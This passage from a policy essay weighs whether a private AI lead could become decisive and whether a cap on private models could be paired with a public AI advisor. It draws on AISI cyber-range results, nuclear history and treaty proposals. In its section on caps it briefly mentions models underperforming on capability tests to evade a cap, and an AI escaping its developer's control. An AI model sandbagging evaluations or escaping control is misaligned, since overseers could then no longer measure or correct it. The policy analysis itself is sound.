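| Year | Leading country | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In this calculation, the leader has no better technology than the others and pulls away only because it started bigger. If the others traded freely with each other, they would pull away from a leader that began with 40% of world output, so the leader must start with more than half.

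The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A quarter cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

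Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader's share of world output would stay the same and it could still outgrow the others, so Forethought does not find this objection convincing. It takes the spread of technology more seriously, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

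A leading country that tried to keep others poorer by withholding its AI would have to block sales that enrich its own companies and the country as a whole. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American companies profit, but the robots are in Germany. Forethought thinks a government might block such sales if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI systems that ran the government and economy for it, or if allied democracies tried to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

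A public advisor would spread technology by design. Foreign engineers could ask it how to build the robots, so a leader that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to shut the advisor down or restrict its answers. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself because better AI brings more use, more revenue and more investment. This cycle does not require secrecy, so a company could widen its lead while a weaker public model was available, provided that customers kept paying for the better one.

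### A small gap in capability and a large one in results

Cybersecurity offers the clearest measurements of how a modest margin can decide an outcome. The simulated company network that AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models is called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the first results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds later ones:

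| Model | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Over 22 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given here | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed only six more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, but it was the first model to finish them all. An attacker who completes half the steps might steal some data but does not control the network.

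A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in skill. If an attack took 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and one failure ended it, an attacker who succeeded at each step 87% of the time would finish about 1% of the time. At 96% per step, the attacker would finish about 27% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models can retry, so this is only an illustration. But it helps explain why a gap that looks small on a general index can determine whether an attack works.

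The first lead did not last long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and GPT-5.5 came out the same month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' view that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The public baseline was further behind. The best open-weight model that AISI tested on this network in July trailed by almost seven months.

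The simulation was easier than a real attack because the attacker began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with modern security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to breach the network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded, in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers eight weeks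 after GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public. At its recent rate, the frontier on Epoch's general index gains about 2 points in eight weeks.

The second test also left out a lot. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off an important Windows safeguard that didn't work well in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also removed the models' own safeguards. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real company networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

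None of this requires a sudden leap in AI. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that the latest models follow long-term trends. AISI was less sure, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend it had measured, in which the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. Even if AI improves steadily, the results could change abruptly once it passes a certain threshold.

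### Defending with the baseline

A private model that can break into a network gives no lasting power if the defenders can find and fix the same flaws with a public one. How good the public model must be depends on the size of the network. Suppose the private model can find n serious flaws, the public model finds each of them with probability b, and defenders fix everything they find. The chance that at least one flaw remains is 1 − bⁿ:

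| Chance that the public model finds a given flaw | 1 flaw | 10 flaws | 30 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A public model that is 90% as good at finding flaws protects a small network fairly well but a large one hardly at all. The table assumes that the public model misses flaws at random, and the results would be worse if it could never find some kinds of flaw. The table also assumes that an attacker needs only one flaw, which is not true of a network with several layers of defence.

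The formula leaves out some of defenders' advantages, such as knowing their own systems and being able to change them. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used a range of frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform and found several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. An attacker would first have needed a similar view of the platform. Defenders can also disconnect machines, restore backups and watch for intruders, whichever model the attacker uses.

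But defenders have to do the work of strengthening their defences. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation to do this within months, before adversaries can exploit the flaws that new models reveal. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the 2026 review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses, and that AI had not enabled a new kind of attack in any of the real cases it saw. This suggests that many victims could have protected themselves with tools they already had. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI in defence, so a public advisor could protect banks much better than small hospitals, even if both could ask it the same questions.

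Even breaking into a thousand companies is far from dominating a country. A state that could switch off a rival's electricity and military communications would be much closer, but it would have to do so before the rival could retaliate, and the rival might retaliate with weapons that don't depend on AI.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. Even this monopoly, the widest margin possible, did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, backing a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, blockading West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, or building its own bomb.

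The American atomic monopoly was less powerful than it sounds. Most American bombs had a yield of about 20 kilotons, and the United States had only about nine of them in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe.

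Readers of *Superintelligence 7* argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world if it had been ruthless. One thought it could have attacked Soviet cities and kept building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that bombing a few cities would have given it a reason to overrun Europe. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second view, at least for the first years. The United States did choose not to use its advantage, but bombing could not have given it control without forcing a surrender.

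The American nuclear lead lasted a long time, but American factories were slow to turn it into bombs, and the Soviet army made up for much of what the Soviet Union lacked. The United States built its early bombs by hand. An AI lead would differ in one important way, because a company can copy a model as soon as it has trained it, and the number of copies it can run is limited mainly by its chips.

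Nuclear weapons also make dominance harder now than it was in 1945. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate even if its AI is years out of date, so a rival with a better private model would have to use it to find every submarine or stop every missile before it could dominate that country. If superintelligence could not make this possible, nuclear states would probably be able to resist a rival with a very wide margin. Even if it could, the rival would need time to build the sensors and interceptors, so any estimate of the required margin has to account for that time.

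### Why there is no single number

If AI doubles the quality of an army every g months and rivals rely on a public advisor L months behind the leader's AI, the leader's army is 2^(L/g) times as good as theirs. Under Lanchester's law, three rivals, each with an army the size of the leader's, can resist up to a threefold quality advantage if they fight one at a time and up to a ninefold advantage if they fight together.

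| Quality doubles every | Advantage with a 4-month lag | Advantage with a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4.8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 23 |
| 1 month | 16 | 512 |

With a four-month lag and a two-month doubling time, the leader defeats three rivals if they are divided but loses if they unite. With the same lag and a 12-month doubling time, it defeats them in neither case. To defeat them united, it would need a lag of more than three years, or more than six if they were also dug in, so that an attacker needed three times their numbers. With a one-month doubling time, a lag of about six months would be enough to defeat united, dug-in rivals.

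The table overstates the leader's advantage by assuming that better AI immediately produces a better army. It may also understate that advantage by assuming that war is the only way to dominate, since a leader might instead persuade, buy or deceive its rivals. But it shows why a 5-point margin on a general index cannot be called safe or dangerous without knowing what the margin allows the leader to do, how quickly the leader could use it and which rivals it would face.

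A public advisor shortens the lag if its operator updates it promptly, and it helps rivals find weaknesses in their own defences, but it does not give them factories, soldiers or a reason to help each other. A margin too small for the United States or China to dominate the other might still let either overpower a country with no nuclear weapons, few chips and nobody to fix its power grid.

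## Could a cap on private development be paired with a public advisor?

Nobody can say in advance how large a private margin would be decisive, so governments might prefer to limit the margin before they find out. They could give everyone a public advisor and also set a binding cap on how capable a private model may be or on the computing power that goes into it. Without the cap, there would still be room for a race above the public advisor, and without the advisor, those who are behind would get nothing in return for agreeing to stay behind.

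### What a cap could limit

The simplest cap limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are running, but would not need to judge the model itself. This makes the cap the easiest to check, but also the crudest.

A cap on tested capability targets what people fear, but it requires tests that developers cannot game. Developers now tune their models to look strong on public benchmarks, and a cap would give them a reason to make their models look weak instead. A model can also improve after the test if its owner gives it better tools or more time to think.

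The third possibility is to cap the margin itself, so that no private model may be more than, say, 10 points or five months ahead of the public one. Inspectors would have to agree on a scale and score the public model and every private model on it. Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag in early 2026 were four and six months, so whether the leader complied with a five-month limit would have depended on which estimate inspectors used.

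These caps would also affect the race differently. In the earlier example, a baseline at 80 took four months to catch up with a private model that stayed at 100, and it would take just as long under a cap fixed at 100. If the cap instead allows a margin of 20 above the baseline, the leader can go to 110 as soon as the baseline reaches 90. A leader that supplies the baseline can raise its own limit sooner by releasing its older models, and a rival that supplies it can hold the leader back by publishing nothing. A cap on the margin would therefore keep competitors close together without necessarily slowing any of them.

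| Cap on | What inspectors must measure | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Chips, their location and their use | More efficient training |
| Tested capability | The model's real ability, including what it hides | Underperforming on the test |
| Margin in points | The same, for every private model and the public one | Keeping the best model secret |
| Margin in months | When each private model was ready, and when the public one matched it | Disputing the dates |

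### The nearest proposals

The proposal closest to a paired scheme is the one by the lawyer O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. He borrows the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which offered the world civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks.
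2. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. This could mean subsidised access to AI models, computing power reserved for running them, or cash.
3. Members would together keep high-risk AI out of the hands of non-members, partly by controlling exports of chips.

The third commitment makes the other two enforceable. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could cut off a state that broke the rules. O'Keefe wants the states that would receive the benefits to help design the scheme from the start, because some of them feel that nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises. Subsidised access to a common model would come close to a single public advisor, though he doesn't propose one.

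The other proposals consist mainly of limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, proposed capping training runs at 10²⁷ operations and running systems at 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a system would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre would also add strict liability for the most dangerous systems and safety rules that tighten with risk. He wants developers to build controllable tools instead of autonomous general intelligence, and expects great benefits from them, but the binding parts of his plan are all restrictions.

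The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and monitor smaller ones. Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI applications, so everyone would retain a baseline, but the treaty is not designed to raise it.

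Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes something milder. Outside evaluators would work within each company with access like an employee's, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says "pacing" does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger.

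In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News reports that the principles would let authorities block the training or release of a model that reached a given capability without matching safeguards (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). This amounts to a conditional cap on tested capability. The principles would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and regulators could extend the wait.

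By the earlier formula for research speed, if capability doubles every four months, a company doing its research with a model 60 days out of date works at 71% of full speed, and at 60% if the model is 90 days out of date. The waiting period regulates the lag between a company's best model and the one that does its research. It doesn't limit how far the company may get ahead of the public.

Amodei's plan also shares little. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, one of the main ways the public baseline catches up.

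| Proposal | Limit | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Safety standards; chip controls on non-members | Yes, as a commitment |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ operations in training, 10²⁰ a second in use | No duty to share |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10²⁴ operations for new training; ban on some research | Existing applications stay available |
| Amodei, 2026 | Safeguards to match capability; a 60- to 90-day wait | No duty to share |

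Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a simpler proposal, a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The article also cites safety experts who think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe draws loosely on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to nuclear power, and other members agreed to help them use it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

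In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2025 nine countries had them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, because many countries that could have built weapons relied on American protection, and others found the cost too high.

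The failures show where a similar bargain over AI might break:

- **Shared technology can build the forbidden thing.** India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.
- **Inspectors may see only what a state declares.** Iraq was a member and hid a large enrichment programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought the power to look more widely.
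- **A member can leave.** North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

O'Keefe recognises the first and third problems. A state could accept shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, so he says that any sharing must be robust to defection. A public advisor that runs on its operator's servers and gives only answers would meet this condition, since the operator could cut off a state that left. But the possibility of being cut off also made Europe uneasy about relying on GPS. States might trust the advisor more if an international body ran it. The IAEA similarly keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails, so that they have less reason to learn to enrich their own uranium.

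The comparison makes AI look easier to inspect than it is. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, but AI chips have many, as O'Keefe acknowledges. An inspector who finds a hidden stock of weapons-grade uranium has found a violation, but a hidden data centre may only house a bank's computers.

### How much a cheat must hide

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an arms agreement may be safer if it leaves both sides with more weapons. His argument concerns missiles that can destroy the other side's missiles before launch. If each side has very few, a cheat could disarm the other with a handful of hidden missiles, but would have to hide far more if each side has many.

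Suppose each missile destroys its target half the time, and a country can deter an attack if more than 5 of its missiles would survive. If each side has N missiles and an attacker fires k at each target, N/2ᵏ survive on average. To reduce the survivors to 5, the attacker needs N × log₂(N/5) missiles in total.

| Missiles each side openly holds | Missiles an attacker needs | Missiles it must hide |
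|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 80 | 320 | 240 |

When the open force grows fourfold, from 20 to 80 missiles, the hidden force a cheater needs grows twelvefold. At 10 missiles, cheating is unnecessary because whoever fires first wins. Complete disarmament would be the most fragile arrangement, since a few hidden missiles would then face no opposing missiles.

A high public baseline might protect an AI agreement in the same way. Suppose a secret model would be decisive only if its training took 100 times as much computation as the public advisor's. Suppose also that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that the cheat wants to finish in 100 days:

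| Public advisor's training | Secret model's training | Chips to hide | Electricity to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁹ | 29 million | 40 gigawatts |

A government might hide 40 megawatts among its ordinary factories. It could not hide 40 gigawatts, which is more than Britain uses on average. (MIRI's cap doesn't quite correspond to the first row. It would apply to new training and leave existing applications in use, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 alone took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.)

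The argument has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Missiles do not help anyone build more missiles, but a cheat could train on the public advisor's answers and ask it for research advice, so a better advisor also makes cheating easier. If this help cut the computation needed to a sixth, a cheat in the last row would still need about 5 million chips, which is too many to hide. The help would matter more in the first row, where a cheat would need only about 5,000.

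The second weakness is more serious: Schelling's arithmetic concerns a lead over a rival, but some dangers do not depend on a lead. If an AI system became able to escape its developer's control at some fixed level of capability, raising the baseline to just below that level would let a cheat reach it with only a small further advance. A high baseline therefore suits a world where people mainly fear domination by a rival, while those who mainly fear the technology itself would want a low one. Aguirre and MIRI are in the second group, which helps explain why they would set caps low or stop progress instead of sharing a rising baseline.

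### Would the cap hold?

A cap on training computation weakens every year because training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples annually, 10²⁷ operations four years from now would train a model as capable as 8 × 10²⁸ would today. To stay as strict as it is now, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 10²⁵. After a little over six years at that rate, it would have to be a thousand times lower, which is the difference between Aguirre's cap and MIRI's. This is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training, but restrictions on research are much harder to check than a ban on large data centres.

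By the same figures, a cluster at the 16-chip limit in MIRI's treaty would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheater could make little progress with clusters that small unless it linked many together.

A developer can also get more out of a model after training by spending more computation each time it answers. Suppose the public advisor solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts and its user can recognise a correct solution. Someone who can run 44 independent attempts will succeed 99% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who can run only one attempt with the same model. A state with 100,000 chips would therefore have an advantage over everyone else even if nobody trained anything better than the public advisor. Of the four proposals, only Aguirre's sets a numerical limit on computation at the time of use, and that limit of 10²⁰ operations a second is generous, equal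 to roughly 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak.

Nobody has solved verification. O'Keefe suggests that members write common standards into their own laws. Experts from an international body would inspect for compliance, members would review each other, and the most powerful states would use their own intelligence services. Devices built into chips might show what the chips had been used for, but he says nobody yet knows how well these would resist a determined government. For comparison, nuclear inspection took decades to develop. He also thinks his scheme works best if private companies build most frontier AI, because governments will be less willing to regulate their own secret projects than to regulate firms.

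His main sanction may not last either, because it depends on members controlling the supply of chips, and China is trying to build its own. A state that can make its own chips loses much less by breaking the rules.

Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to make any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed in September to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not shown them everything an employee would see. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not game. A company could follow the rules wherever evaluators can see and train its best model somewhere else. Evaluators inside companies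 would also see nothing of a government's own programme, and that kind of hidden capability makes pacing between states hardest to sustain.

### One company's restraint and the White House Accord

Without a binding cap, a company could still slow down alone. Gan calculates what this would achieve in his model of three racing laboratories, where each spends 50% of its computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One laboratory cuts its share, and its two rivals then choose the share that suits them best:

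| Share chosen by the restrained laboratory | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three were bound | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Near-total restraint by one laboratory achieves only about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if every laboratory followed it. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but their response depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large compared with the rest of a laboratory's value, and otherwise they speed up. His main case is exactly on the boundary between the two responses.

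Anthropic is now trying something similar. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027 at the earliest, and may delay it further if its security is not ready. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. By the formula used above, a 14-day wait leaves the company at 92% of full speed, so the test will show more about whether the rule is workable than about how much it slows research.

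Amodei thinks restraint can spread by example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Gan's model does not include this effect, and OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that it exists. But companies have much more reason to let a rival slow down alone, because slowing down gives up a company's lead, while admitting evaluators barely reduces it.

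On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In his model it therefore doesn't slow the race.

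It could still reduce the danger by making laboratories spend more on safety, but Gan's model suggests that they would offset part of the gain. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories would raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on pace, it would be 4.1%. Gan warns that his model cannot predict how well the audits would work.

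An agreement between competitors to slow down may also be illegal. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. A government could solve this by imposing the cap itself, which would also bind companies that would not have volunteered.

### Korea's ban on private tutoring

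South Korea once tried to combine equal public provision with a ban on private advantages above it. From 1974 the government assigned pupils in the largest cities to high schools by lottery instead of by entrance exam, to stop families competing for the best schools. But universities still chose among applicants, and families who wanted an edge paid for private lessons. On 30 July 1980 the military government banned most private tutoring.

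The ban did not remove the reason for tutoring. Places at the best universities were limited, so a pupil gained by being better taught than others, however good the schools were. Some families hired tutors in secret and paid extra for the risk, so the advantage went to those who could best afford it. Governments later relaxed the rules, and from 1989 university students could tutor legally. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban on 27 April 2000. It accepted that the state might act against very expensive tutoring but held that a general ban restricted the rights of parents and children too much. In 2024, 80% of school pupils took private lessons.

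A private AI model would be harder to hide than a tutor in a living room, because training one takes a large data centre. So the Korean tutoring ban is weak evidence about whether inspectors could detect a breach, but better evidence about demand. Equal provision did not stop people from competing to get ahead of one another. A cap might therefore meet more resistance in trade and war, where people also compete for position, than in medicine. The ban also shows that a cap is easy to attack in court if it treats every private advantage alike. A rule limited to the few largest training runs would interfere with far fewer people.

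### What a cap would cost

An absolute cap would eventually stop the public advisor from improving too, because once the public baseline reached the cap, nobody would be allowed to build a better model to publish. A government could exempt only the public project. But the project's staff would then have the strongest model in the world whenever they had trained a new model but not yet released it, with no competitor to reveal how they were using it. Releasing each model sooner would shorten this period but leave less time to check whether the model helps people make weapons.

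A delay would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, that threshold would be only about 0.7 points.

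Those thresholds are low, and supporters of a cap can reasonably say that a year of safety work might achieve much more. But they assume the year would be well spent. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A cap that only one side obeyed could also raise the risk. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible as well as undesirable because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

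Enforcement would also concentrate power. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would form the core and could deny chips to everyone outside. He would admit most states that accept the terms, but does not settle whether membership should be limited to democracies. Beijing already sees such plans as a way to keep China behind. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump rejected the same plan for the opposite reason, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

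The nuclear treaty has the same inequality, since five states kept the weapons that the others gave up. Those states had their weapons before the treaty, but the enforcer of an AI cap would gain its advantage by enforcing it. It would need access to all private models to test them, and it would want strong AI of its own to keep ahead of anyone who broke the cap. A government that hosted the inspectors could learn from them that its rivals had nothing better than the public advisor, and so how small a secret lead would put it ahead.
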